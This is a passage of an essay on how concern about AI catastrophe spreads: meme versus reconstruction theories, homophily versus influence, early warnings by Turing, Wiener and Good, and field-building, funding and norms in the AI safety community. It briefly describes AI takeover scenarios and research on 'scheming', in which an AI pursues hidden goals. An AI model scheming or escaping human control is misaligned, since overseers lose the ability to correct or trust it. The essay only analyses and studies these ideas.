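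The anthropologist Dan Sperber has a deeper objection, that people mostly don't copy ideas at all. He argues that a copy must get the features it shares with the original from that original. If each person in a chain sees the previous person's drawing for a few seconds and then redraws it, a meaningless scribble will have changed into something else after ten people. A five-pointed star will still be a five-pointed star, because people recognise it and draw the star they already know how to draw, not because they copy it more carefully. Sperber thinks culture works largely like this. People take hints from one another and rebuild the idea from what is already in their heads, so retellings tend to converge on forms that people find easy to produce.

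His view and the meme theorist's lead to different predictions about AI. If people copy the argument with random errors, the garbled versions should vary widely, but if they rebuild it, the garbled versions should resemble one another and stories people already knew. Robot uprisings have been a familiar story since the play *R.U.R.* in 1920. Andreessen's toaster comparison is a reply to that story, not to the argument from instrumental convergence. Sceptics, like frightened readers, seem able to rebuild the argument into something easier.

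Rebuilding can also repair an argument. A student who follows a proof will correct a misprint in it without being told, and someone who understands why almost any goal gives a machine reasons to resist being switched off can recover that point from a bad newspaper summary. How well an argument survives retelling therefore depends partly on whether its steps follow from one another, which isn't true of the Xhosa prophecy or the cake recipe.

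## How can social influence be told apart from good evidence?

People concerned about AI catastrophe tend to know one another. They go to the same conferences, work for the same few organisations and sometimes share houses. Critics often take these ties as a sign that the belief spreads socially, though accelerationists also know one another, as do people who share a profession or hobby. Friends might agree about AI for at least three reasons.

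Friends may share a concern about AI catastrophe for three reasons. The first is influence, where one friend persuades or pressures the other. The second is homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, so friends may agree even if neither influenced the other. The third is that both were exposed to the same thing, which could be good evidence, such as a demonstration of what a model can do, or a misleading film.

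Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the difference between social influence and other reasons friends act alike with a question parents ask: "If your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might say yes because Joey inspires him. Or they might have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters, which comes from the same thrill-seeking that makes them both jump off bridges. Or they might both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940, when jumping is safer than staying. Only in the first case would stopping Joey also tend to stop Ian.

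Concerned people generally think they share a worry because each of them has seen evidence for it, rather than because they influenced one another. Sceptics can say something similar about themselves, since two engineers who watch the same model fail at simple tasks may both stop worrying without ever discussing it.

### Friends who agree without influence

Suppose a town has 500 computer scientists, 50 per cent of whom are concerned about AI catastrophe, and 500 other people, 10 per cent of whom are. Everyone has ten friends, nine from their own group and one from the other. They choose friends by profession, not by their opinions about AI, and nobody has ever changed anyone's mind.

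On average, a computer scientist has 4.6 concerned friends (half of the nine who are computer scientists, plus a tenth of the one who isn't). Anyone else has 1.4 (a tenth of the nine who aren't computer scientists, plus half of the one who is). Of the 300 concerned people, 250 are computer scientists, so a concerned person has on average (250 × 4.6 + 50 × 1.4) / 300 = 4.07 concerned friends. Of the 700 unconcerned people, 250 are computer scientists, so an unconcerned person has on average (250 × 4.6 + 450 × 1.4) / 700 = 2.54.

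A survey of the town would therefore find that about 41 per cent of a concerned person's friends are concerned, compared with about 25 per cent of an unconcerned person's friends. Researchers could easily mistake this difference for contagion.

If the surveyor asks about profession, the gap disappears. Among computer scientists, the concerned and the unconcerned have the same share of concerned friends, 46 per cent, and there is no difference among the other townspeople either. But the surveyor has to know to ask about profession. If people had sorted themselves by something nobody thought to ask about, such as a taste for abstract argument, the gap would remain and still look like influence.

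The example also doesn't explain why computer scientists are more concerned in the first place. They may understand AI better, or they may have been influenced by novels that many of them read as teenagers.

A similar mistake can occur in health research. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two students who become friends because both have recently been injured. Their injuries also affect their weight. A researcher who doesn't know about the injuries might conclude that one friend's change in weight caused the other's.

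### Why following people over time is not enough

One way to look for social influence is to track who changes first. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler did this with decades of records from a heart study in Framingham, Massachusetts, and found that people were more likely to become obese if a friend, sibling or spouse had. *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* recounts the controversy that followed, in which critics argued that homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, could have produced the same result.

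Shalizi and Thomas explain that a person's past behaviour gives information about their friends' hidden traits. Suppose anxious people befriend one another, and anxiety makes people more likely to become concerned about AI. If Joey became concerned last year, he is probably anxious. His friend Ian is then probably anxious too, and so more likely than average to become concerned this year. Joey's concern therefore predicts Ian's, even if they have never discussed AI. No amount of observational data can separate this from influence unless the researcher measures the hidden trait or makes strong assumptions about how the process works.

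Christakis and Fowler also argued that one-sided friendships can help distinguish influence from a common cause. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a common cause should affect them equally. Shalizi and Thomas tested this on simulated networks of 400 people who never influenced one another. The simulated people preferred to name friends near the middle of the range on a hidden trait, so those they named differed systematically from those who named them. The results leaned in the direction that Christakis and Fowler's argument would attribute to influence in about 77 per cent of 5,000 runs, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected without a bias.

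A second simulation produced the opposite mistake. Everyone began with a choice made by coin toss, then repeatedly copied the choice of a random neighbour. Because people of the same type mostly knew one another, each type drifted towards its own choice. Type soon predicted choice, although type did not affect choice. The association reversed during a single run.

Programmers might be more concerned about AI than lawyers because the concern started by chance among a few programmers and spread to others, since programmers mostly know other programmers. The difference may therefore not come from programmers' understanding of AI. If economists turned out to be unusually sceptical, their scepticism could have spread the same way.

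Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. He suggests that this gap in knowledge affects how they judge the risk. That may well be true, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and jobs in AI safety attract worried people as well as teaching them the vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. A sceptic could also point out that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. Neither correlation shows whether people's knowledge shaped their views or their views shaped what they learned.

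Another difficulty remains even when nobody chooses their friends. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, calls it the reflection problem. A researcher wants to know whether a group's average behaviour influences its members. But that average is made up of the members' own behaviour, so the two move together, like a person and their mirror image.

Suppose a researcher visits many laboratories and scores each person's concern about AI risk. Each score turns out to equal the hours that person has spent reading about AI risk plus the average for their lab. Someone who has read for six hours, in a lab where the average is four, scores ten.

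Colleagues might explain to one another what they have read, so that each hour of the average colleague's reading adds a point to everyone's score. Or they might never discuss the content, and each person might absorb half of the lab's average level of concern. That average is eight, so absorbing half of it adds four points, and the person who has read for six hours still scores ten. Everyone else's score is also the same in both cases, so the researcher can't tell from the scores whether a lab is sharing evidence or conforming.

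Manski found that researchers can't infer whether a group's behaviour influences its members unless they already know which group each person belongs to. Even then, it depends on how the factors that define the groups are related to the factors that directly affect the behaviour. For beliefs about AI, even identifying the group is hard, because it might be someone's office, a forum they read without posting, or three friends from university.

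### Tests that give different answers

Progress is still possible because the three explanations predict different things about when the belief appears and who adopts it. The table gives the predictions for the simplest case, where only one cause is at work.

| Test | If influence is the cause | If homophily is the cause | If shared evidence is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing: when does the belief appear? | After new social ties | Before the ties | After events in AI, with or without new ties |
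| Exposure: do arguments move people who have no tie to the group? | Rarely | Mainly people who resemble its members | Yes, and sound arguments move them more |
| Independent arrival: do outsiders reach the view alone? | Rarely | Yes, if they resemble members | Yes, if they have the same evidence |
| Belief against interest: do people hold the view when it costs them? | Only if the group makes up the loss | Yes, if it suits their temperament | Yes |
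| Leaving the group: does the belief last? | It fades | It lasts | It lasts until the evidence changes |
| Near-term forecasts: are they accurate? | No more than outsiders' | No more than outsiders' | More than outsiders' |

Timing is a poor guide to why someone became worried when one event brings both evidence and new friends. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 gave people a reason to think about AI, and it probably also led some of them to forums and meetings where they met others who were worried. People may also misremember their earlier views. Someone who became concerned in 2023 may sincerely recall having always been uneasy about computers, and someone who has lost interest may forget how worried they once were.

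The exposure test can't always separate the effect of good evidence from the effect of a persuasive speaker. A stranger who is more worried after a lecture may have followed the argument, liked the speaker, or given the answer the researchers seemed to want. Independent arrival is hard to establish because two people who have never met may have read the same book.

People who make sacrifices for a belief are usually sincere, but sincere beliefs can be false. Martyrs have died for religions that contradict one another. It is also hard to know whether someone has lost more than they gained. Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak freely, and he gained a much larger audience. A more informative case would be someone whose employer, friends and admirers all disapprove of the view, and who has no new group to join. An investor in AI companies who became concerned and told only their spouse might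 qualify, though researchers would have trouble finding such a person because the concern is private.

People often leave a group because they have stopped believing, so doubt among former members doesn't show that losing their friends changed their minds. Former members may also keep a belief out of habit, as when someone who left a church years ago still fears hell. The best cases to study are people who drift away for unrelated reasons, such as having a baby or moving abroad.

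Forecasts are the most direct check on whether a group has noticed something about the world, but they are mostly about how capable AI will be next year. Someone could predict that correctly and still be wrong about whether capable machines would escape human control. Forecasts help settle the dispute only where the concerned and the sceptics made different predictions in advance. Once the results are in, it is also easy to find a few people in any large group who were right.

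### The worry before there was a community

Whether people reached the view independently is the easiest of these tests to apply to those worried about AI catastrophe, because the worry is more than half a century older than LessWrong. In a 1951 talk, the mathematician Alan Turing reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

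The mathematician Wiener (1960) made a more detailed argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He started from programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Such machines find strategies that their designers did not foresee, and they act faster than people can follow, so people may understand what is happening only when it is too late to stop it. They also do what people tell them to do, which may not be what those people want. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making far more bottles than anyone will buy. A machine that learned warfare from a badly scored war game might win on points at the cost of national survival.

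Wiener's bottle factory is a clear forerunner of Bostrom's paperclip maker. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads Wiener as warning that capable machines may question human control and try to reverse it. Wiener's view that complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together gives this reading some support. But the factory bankrupts its owner by following instructions, not by rebelling.

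The statistician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is a less straightforward case. He thought a machine far cleverer than any person could design even better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". People would never need to invent anything else, as long as the machine was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. The documentary maker Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage often leave out this condition. But although Good saw the problem of control, he began the same paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early.

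Good later changed his mind, according to Barrat, who found a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998, aged 82, for a computing award. In it he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and perhaps only his assistant knew it existed. It is hard to see what social reward he could have expected for it.

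These three people were less independent than they look. Turing and Good worked together at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, and discussed machine intelligence there after hours, as Muggleton recounts in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*. Turing and Wiener both cited Samuel Butler, the Victorian author of *Erewhon*, who had already imagined machines taking over. Wiener did have a reason that Butler lacked, because the new machines could to some degree think and communicate, while Butler's had only physical power.

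Still, the early statements show that people can come to the idea without being recruited. Nobody paid these men to work on AI safety, and there was no movement for them to join. The statements also show that Sankar is about fifty years too late in dating the first prophecies to the early 2000s.

The early warnings from Turing and Wiener don't show that machines could take control, even if each man reached the idea independently. People have repeatedly concluded on their own that the sun goes round the earth. The warnings are also little evidence that the concern was responding to facts, since nobody in 1951 could observe a machine that threatened to take control. Turing would presumably have reasoned the same way whether or not such machines would turn out to be dangerous. Wiener's case is a little stronger, because he would have had less to say if the checkers programs had never surprised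 anyone.

There is also a selection effect, since we remember these warnings partly because the subject later became famous. Wiener complained that many people had "pooh-poohed" the danger, presumably without a sceptics' movement prompting them. Some of them may have thought about it carefully, but few historians have looked for them.

The origin of an idea can't explain why thousands of other people adopted it decades later. LessWrong's readers might have accepted the argument because it was sound, or because people they liked accepted it. Wang traces the culture of the AI safety community to transhumanism and to cybernetics, the field Wiener founded. If Wang is right, today's concern is partly inherited from these writers, so we can't count it as independent confirmation of what they said.

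### Experiments that can detect influence

The most reliable way to detect social influence is to randomise who is exposed to whom. *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) lists several ways to do this. Researchers can assign people's companions at random, change the behaviour of some randomly chosen people and observe their friends, or leave friendships alone and randomise whether people see what their friends have done.

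Eckles and Bakshy's own study used the last method on Facebook. For a small, random share of pairs of a user and a web link, the site hid friends' posts sharing the link from that user. Any difference in how often users shared the link must have come from seeing a friend's post. Eckles and Bakshy also estimated the effect in the ordinary way, by comparing users who had seen a friend share a link with users who had not. This overstated the influence by 320 per cent, to more than four times its true size.

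Adjusting for the variables researchers usually have, such as age and sex, made little difference. Adjusting for closely related past behaviour removed 91 per cent of the error, and using more than 3,700 kinds of past behaviour removed over 97 per cent. Sharing a link is much less serious than believing that humanity may die out, so the size of the error may not be the same for both. But if the same pattern holds, a survey that records only age, sex and education would do little to separate influence from homophily among people worried about AI. Researchers would need to know what those people thought about related questions before they met anyone who was worried. Eckles and Bakshy warn that their method may work less well for rare or new behaviour, and for most people an opinion about AI catastrophe is very new.

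Studies that randomly assign people's companions have produced mixed results. Eckles and Bakshy mention a study of rice planters that found a larger effect of co-workers on productivity than any other study in a review of the subject, and a study of professional golfers that found no significant effect of playing partners. An estimate from one setting is therefore a poor guide to another, so researchers would have to measure social influence on beliefs about AI directly.

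Even a perfect experiment of this kind might not separate influence from evidence. If a friend sends you a link to a sound paper and it convinces you, the Facebook design counts that as the friend's influence, even though the paper persuaded you. Researchers could instead give strangers either a sound argument about AI or a version with a serious error added, and tell a random half of each group that people they admire accept it. If the endorsement changed people's minds and the error made no difference, they would be following the endorsers, whereas if only the sound version changed their minds, they would be following the argument. Researchers could test sceptical arguments the same way.

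Field did part of this for AI by randomly assigning his experts to one of four readings. Three warned about AI or other technology. The fourth, a baseline, was a *WIRED* article about AI that avoided both existential risk and artificial general intelligence. This design can test whether a text changes minds without any influence from friends. But only 10 per cent of the people he invited took part, and with 111 participants there were fewer than 30 per reading, enough to detect only fairly large effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience became more worried after a talk and discussion, but the people in it had chosen to attend.

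No published study seems to have assigned people to companions at random and then measured their beliefs about AI catastrophe. Training programmes in AI safety could do this without much difficulty by allocating rooms or discussion groups by lot and asking each participant for a probability of catastrophe before arrival and again a year later. If those who roomed with very worried people ended up more worried than those who roomed with calmer ones, homophily could not be the reason, because nobody chose their roommate. AI companies could do the same by assigning new employees to teams at random. In both cases, the results would hold only for the kind of people who apply to these programmes or companies.

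## How do people join the AI safety community, and what do its norms do to their beliefs?

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors, is the main sociological study of the AI safety community. It asks the reader to imagine being a computer science student who cares about ethics. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds forums where people debate how AI will shape the future. These discussions lead the student to decide to work on AI risk, and then to take a job at a company that builds language models. In the evenings, the student reads papers from the same forums about making the models safer. The student notices only then that the community that influenced these decisions is also shaping how industry, universities, the media and governments think about AI.

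Ahmed and her co-authors call the AI safety community an epistemic community, meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four activities that help form it. Forums and careers advice bring newcomers in and give them people to talk to. Forecasts attach dates and probabilities to the danger. Research papers turn a moral concern into technical problems, and prize competitions pay people, including outsiders, to work on questions the community cares about. They mainly argue that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They add that members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, so the community's ideas will stay influential.

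Ahmed and her co-authors describe how the community develops and maintains itself, and chose not to examine parallel groups, such as researchers in AI ethics, in any depth. Their account makes it plausible that a student could pass from a forum to a course to a job among people who know one another. But they didn't measure anyone's beliefs before and after joining, so they can't show that the student would otherwise have thought differently about AI. Without a comparison group, it is also hard to tell what is unusual about this community. A similar study of epidemiologists would presumably also find shared values, favourite methods, careers advisers and prizes.

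The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix (2024) that many of the papers had been hard to publish elsewhere and that the contributors reviewed one another's work. AI safety researchers who publish on their own forums describe a similar history. Sympathetic reviewers may miss mistakes in either case, but a critic would still have to identify the mistakes.

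### From a reading group to a job

Members of the community call organised recruitment and training "field-building". EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines it as growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety as an intellectual community.

People often come across the ideas long before they meet an organiser. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's most prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writings, including a Harry Potter fan fiction, shaped their decision to join. Others start with a university club, retreat or workshop, all of which became more common in 2022 and 2023. An interested student might then take an introductory course from BlueDot, a training organisation, and later apply to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. After that, they might take a job at an AI company or non-profit, or get a grant to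 work independently.

EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, which gathers other people's estimates, reports that the field had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, including 600 in technical work. Since 2020, the number of technical staff has grown by 21 per cent a year and the number of other staff by 30 per cent. At those rates, the field added only about 220 people in the latest year. The analysis also reports that 37 per cent of BlueDot's 2022 cohort work full-time in AI safety, and that programmes spend between $5,000 and $40,000 for each person who changes career.

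People who give up their evenings for a course on AI safety have usually begun to take the subject seriously, and some would have entered the field without it, so the 37 per cent is not a conversion rate. To measure the course's effect fairly, we would have to compare them with similar people who wanted a place and didn't get one.

Applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and Transformer describes admission as nearly as competitive as Harvard's. Growth of 21 to 30 per cent a year would only about double the number of jobs in three years. So at this stage the programmes mostly turn people away. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that recruiters are pressing reluctant people to join, although earlier recruitment may have helped create the demand for places.

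*Now what*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a researcher who has also worked on field-building, describes course graduates stuck in a "grey zone". They had believed that taking the right series of courses would eventually make them AI safety researchers, then found that the next step was far harder than the last. A couple of those the writer spoke to had lost interest in the field altogether. They would be worth interviewing about the risk itself, since they had lost a prospective career without anyone refuting the argument that the risk is real.

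Personal ties matter most at the last step, hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that hiring somebody he already knows is much easier, whereas a stranger is "literally a random person from the internet". When a small field hires this way, people who already go to its parties have an advantage over equally able people who don't, and those who go are probably more likely to agree with their future colleagues.

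### The case for recruiting two people

*Now what* also describes "the classic EA pyramid scheme argument", which is that if you bring two people like yourself into the field, you have doubled your impact.

Suppose a researcher does one unit of useful work a year. If she stops to recruit, and two equally good people take up research because of her, the field gets two units instead of one. If those two each recruit two more people instead of doing research, it gets four, and after ten rounds it would get 1,024. But only the people recruited in the last round do research. As the post points out, if everyone follows the argument, nobody does any.

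The doubling also depends on the recruits not joining anyway. If each of the two had a 50% chance of joining anyway, the recruiter has added one unit on average, the same as if she had done her own work instead of recruiting. If a friend, a course organiser and a careers adviser each take credit for the same two people, they will count six recruits between them.

People do use the argument when choosing jobs. On the forum page where *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture* appears, one person is deciding between direct work on AI safety and a role at 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization with roots in effective altruism. A key consideration for them is "the basic leverage argument" in favor of 80,000 Hours.

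The multiplier argument isn't specific to AI. Anyone who thinks a cause is important could use it, so it gives people a motive to spread their belief whether or not it is true. That motive alone doesn't make recruiting suspicious. A villager who finds that the well is contaminated also does more good by telling two neighbours than by just avoiding the water. Recruiting becomes a problem when it turns into a job and nobody rechecks the evidence.

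Some field-builders have noticed this. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that people who want to get others working on AI safety have an incentive not to worry much about whether their arguments are solid. Many of them are not experts in AI safety or machine learning, and became recruiters because they thought the issue was important. The post proposes that organisers count it as an achievement when someone considers a new idea, even if that person isn't convinced. An organiser who adopted that standard would lose nothing if a thoughtful student left unpersuaded, unlike one who reports the number of career changes to a funder.

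*Now what* instead criticizes people for building pipelines into a field they haven't worked in. It argues that they should first try research themselves, perhaps for six months, and find out what it is like to have an idea fail, because otherwise they will send newcomers to whichever researchers already look successful. The field would then become a monoculture in which one mistake spreads to everyone.

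The post supports this with Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem. The squared error of a group's average guess equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. Suppose a technology will arrive in ten years. If two forecasters both guess 14, each is off by four years, and so is their average. If one guesses 6 and the other guesses 14, each is still off by four, but their average is exactly right. In this second case, the average squared error and the variance are both 16, so the squared error of the average is zero.

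The theorem holds individual accuracy fixed. If the right answer is close to 10, two people who both say 10 don't benefit from adding a third who says 40. If recruiters add only people who think alike, the group loses the chance for errors to cancel, but adding sceptics helps only if they are about as accurate as the people already there. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether sceptics are that accurate.

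### What members reward

Newcomers cannot check every argument, so they defer to people who seem to know more. *Big Picture AI Safety (2024)* asked 17 people working on AI safety for their own views and told them not to defer to others, which suggests that deference is not rare in the field. Participants disagreed with the community's standard views more than the interviewer expected. They weren't a random sample, so they may have been unusually independent. Still, anyone who looks only at the best-known members' public statements seems likely to overestimate how much the rest agree.

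LessWrong builds some deference into its software. *From paperclips to bombs* explains that moderators read every newcomer's first contribution before it appears, and that votes from users with better standing count for more. This may well keep the quality up, but it also gives people who have already won the approval of earlier readers the most say over what later readers see. Members are fairly alike to begin with, since more than half work in computing and about two thirds are atheists.

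But LessWrong has readers vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it. A commenter can therefore see that forty people thought an objection was worth reading even though most of them disagreed with it.

Members often ask one another for a "p(doom)", a personal probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The habit has spread beyond the community, and Hendrix recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer went round the room at one of his AI forums trying to get everyone to give theirs. A number is clearer than a phrase like "serious risk", which two people can both endorse when one means 5 per cent and the other 80. But forecasters learn by finding out that they were wrong, which nobody could do after extinction. Forecasts about next year's models are better for this because they can be checked. Someone who hasn't studied the question but has to give a p(doom) in front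 of colleagues will probably pick a number close to theirs. Giving that number is then mostly a way to show membership of the group.

Jargon works in a similar way. One sentence in *Now what* uses "theory of change", "timelines" and "RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) without explaining any of them. Every technical field has such terms, and they save time. Some also presuppose a conclusion, since two people comparing their "timelines" have usually already agreed that something very important is going to arrive.

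Much of the community's work appears on LessWrong, on the more selective AI Alignment Forum, or as preprints that no journal has reviewed. Researchers need the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. According to *Transformer*, they tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to do it.

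Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, described how somebody who expects AI to take off within two years might feel that there is no time to write. If so, the people most convinced that time is short will share their reasons with the fewest outsiders. This is a concrete version of the more sweeping claim in *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* that the community is "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency".

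There are also more ordinary explanations. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months, by which time the models studied are out of date. That delay is a problem whether or not AI is dangerous, and machine-learning researchers of every kind rely on preprints. Reviews have also got worse, as overworked academics are using chatbots to write them. For years most academics dismissed alignment work as "very fringe", in Krueger's words, so the community built its own venues partly because it had few others. One reader, however, replied to Transformer that most MATS scholars do publish at the main conferences.

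Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to measure how much outside checking alignment research gets. In a pilot of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations at some length. The sample is so small that the true share of independently verified papers could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie, who proposes a code of conduct to fix the gap, also coded all ten papers alone. The pilot has no comparison with ordinary machine-learning papers, where such checks may be just as scarce. Still, the result suggests that alignment researchers are willing to admit doubts in print but seldom have anyone else test their claims.

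Transformer quotes a group of researchers who fear that studies of "scheming", in which an AI system pursues hidden goals, could repeat the mistakes of ape-language research fifty years ago, when scientists who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into their signs. Most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon, and people in that position tend to over-interpret ambiguous behaviour. These researchers take the risk of scheming seriously, which is why they want better experiments.

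### Criticism that pays

Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder of AI safety, has paid people to challenge its views. In 2023 it held a contest for essays that might change how its staff thought about AI. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest (2023)* lists among the winners an essay arguing from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within decades, and another that put the chance of an AI deceiving its makers in the way many safety researchers fear at under 1 per cent by default. One commenter was surprised that the judges had liked the markets essay so much, because it seemed obvious to him that markets did not expect transformative AI that soon.

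A group that only wanted to protect its beliefs would be unlikely to fund a prize for dissent. The evidence would be stronger if the funder had changed its grants because of an essay, since a funder can easily offer such a prize and then ignore the essays.

Criticism is also common on the community's forums, but much of it concerns how to do AI safety well and assumes that somebody should do it. *AI safety undervalues founders*, for example, argues that the community gives more prestige to rigour and solitary technical brilliance than to building organisations and managing people. If that is right, the multiplier argument has had less effect on the culture than one might think, since people still admire researchers more than the recruiters they say can do twice as much good.

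A newcomer can therefore win approval by finding a flaw in an argument, which is a healthier incentive than most political movements offer. It is less clear whether someone can win approval by concluding that the community's work is unnecessary. The contest is some evidence that a well-argued case for low risk gets a hearing, but little evidence about whether the person who made it would still want to work in the field.

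### Salaries, grants and friends

Government agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so most organisations in the field depend on donors who worry about AI. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave more than $205 million to groups working on transformative AI between January 2024 and late 2025. EA Crux Project estimates that philanthropic funding for the field totalled $110–130 million in 2024. If the two totals cover the same kinds of grant, which they may not, Coefficient Giving supplies most of the money.

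The donors, researchers and people at the companies also know one another. METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI models, grew out of the Alignment Research Center and has hired people from AI companies and effective altruist organisations. The centre's founder is married to a senior adviser on AI at Coefficient Giving. Transformer reports that most safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends or partners who work in their own office or at an AI company. It notes that academics, too, tend to marry each other.

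An AI safety researcher who came to think the danger negligible might need a new job, and some of her friends might feel awkward around her. These pressures may help explain why she stays concerned, as with other beliefs that mark membership of a group, but funders choose people who already take the danger seriously. Someone with her skills could often earn far more by building AI than by working on its risks at a non-profit.

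The collapse of one donor provides a rough test of whether belief in AI catastrophe depended on funding. Ahmed told Hendrix that she began the study in 2022 because Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was putting large sums into the community. She asked her co-authors what use the research would be if the community had dissolved a year later. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and its grant-making fund closed, but in 2024 Ahmed thought the community was bigger than ever. FTX's money was evidently not the only reason the community's members believed in AI catastrophe. The test is rough because other donors stayed, and because ChatGPT came out in the month FTX went bankrupt and gave people a new reason to take AI seriously.

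Ahmed's other observations show that people can accept funding or join the community without sharing all its beliefs, so counting grants or people in effective altruist merchandise would overestimate the number of believers. Some computer science professors took FTX money to free themselves from a semester's teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant. She has also met people wearing the merchandise who told her that they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community.

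Her most serious complaint is about disclosure. She says she and her colleagues have seen forum posts advising people to play down a project's connection to effective altruism. Organisers may do this because the name puts people off, especially since Bankman-Fried's disgrace. But a student who doesn't know that the same donors paid for the course, the book and the careers adviser may mistake three recommendations for independent opinions.

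### Who writes papers with whom

Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, doubts that the community is insular. He points to members in many countries and professions, including people who build AI for a living and would lose out if governments restricted it. But he defines the community by shared concern, and counts people in other fields who have never called themselves members. That definition is bound to make the community look varied, and its members can still have learned their views from the same few websites.

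In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined who writes papers together in AI safety and AI ethics, the field concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about either field from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of co-authorships stayed within one field.

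For every collaboration between a safety author and an ethics author, there were about 2.8 between safety authors and 2.1 between ethics authors. So 4.9 out of every 5.9 collaborations, or 83 per cent, were within one field. The figures fit together this way if one leaves out authors whose work mixes the two fields. The divide between pure specialists is real, but Roytburg and Miller classify 51 per cent of the authors in the network as mixed.

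They also found that the most connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields, which they take as a sign that contact depends on a fragile handful of people. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people write with many others, and would exist even if researchers in the two fields got along perfectly.

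Many of these authors may not belong to the AI safety community. Roytburg and Miller count 9,634 people who wrote only safety papers, whereas EA Crux Project counts about 600 full-time technical staff. Some of the difference is students and professors who occasionally publish on safety, but many are probably engineers who work on the reliability of AI systems and have no ties to the community. The network also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the community's discussion takes place.

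Even a complete map of co-authors would show little about why anyone believes in AI catastrophe, since specialists in other fields, such as chemists, also mostly write papers with each other. Roytburg and Miller say that they measured social and institutional separation, and that people may read work by authors they never write with. The separation also runs in both directions, so if it makes safety researchers' views suspect, it does the same for the ethics researchers who criticise them.

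### How other fields recruit

Social networks and institutions have helped spread both true and false ideas. In 1945 the physicist Max Delbrück began teaching a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, on the viruses that infect bacteria, which drew physicists and chemists into what became molecular biology. One foundation, Rockefeller, had paid for much of the early work, and the members of Delbrück's circle were close friends who shared unpublished results. Nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that genes are made of DNA. Phrenologists also had societies, journals and popular lecturers, but they were wrong that the shape of the skull reveals a person's character.

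Fields recruit people in much the same way whether their ideas spread by evidence or by social forces, so we can't tell which kind of field AI safety is from its clubs, courses and donors. Within AI research, for example, interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, has become fashionable partly for ordinary reasons. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on it in universities, explain that students need advisers, "there is free pizza", and funders need people to give grants to.

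The training programmes could find out more than anyone has so far about how joining affects people's beliefs. The figures they are known for are counts of careers, because that is what their funders pay for, and few studies have recorded what people believed both before and after joining. MATS rejects most of its applicants, including many who narrowly miss a place. Besides assigning roommates at random, it could compare how views change over two years among those who narrowly got in and those who narrowly didn't. The two groups would have started with similar interests and ability, and most of them with similar opinions about AI.

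## Does concern about AI win converts the way religions do?

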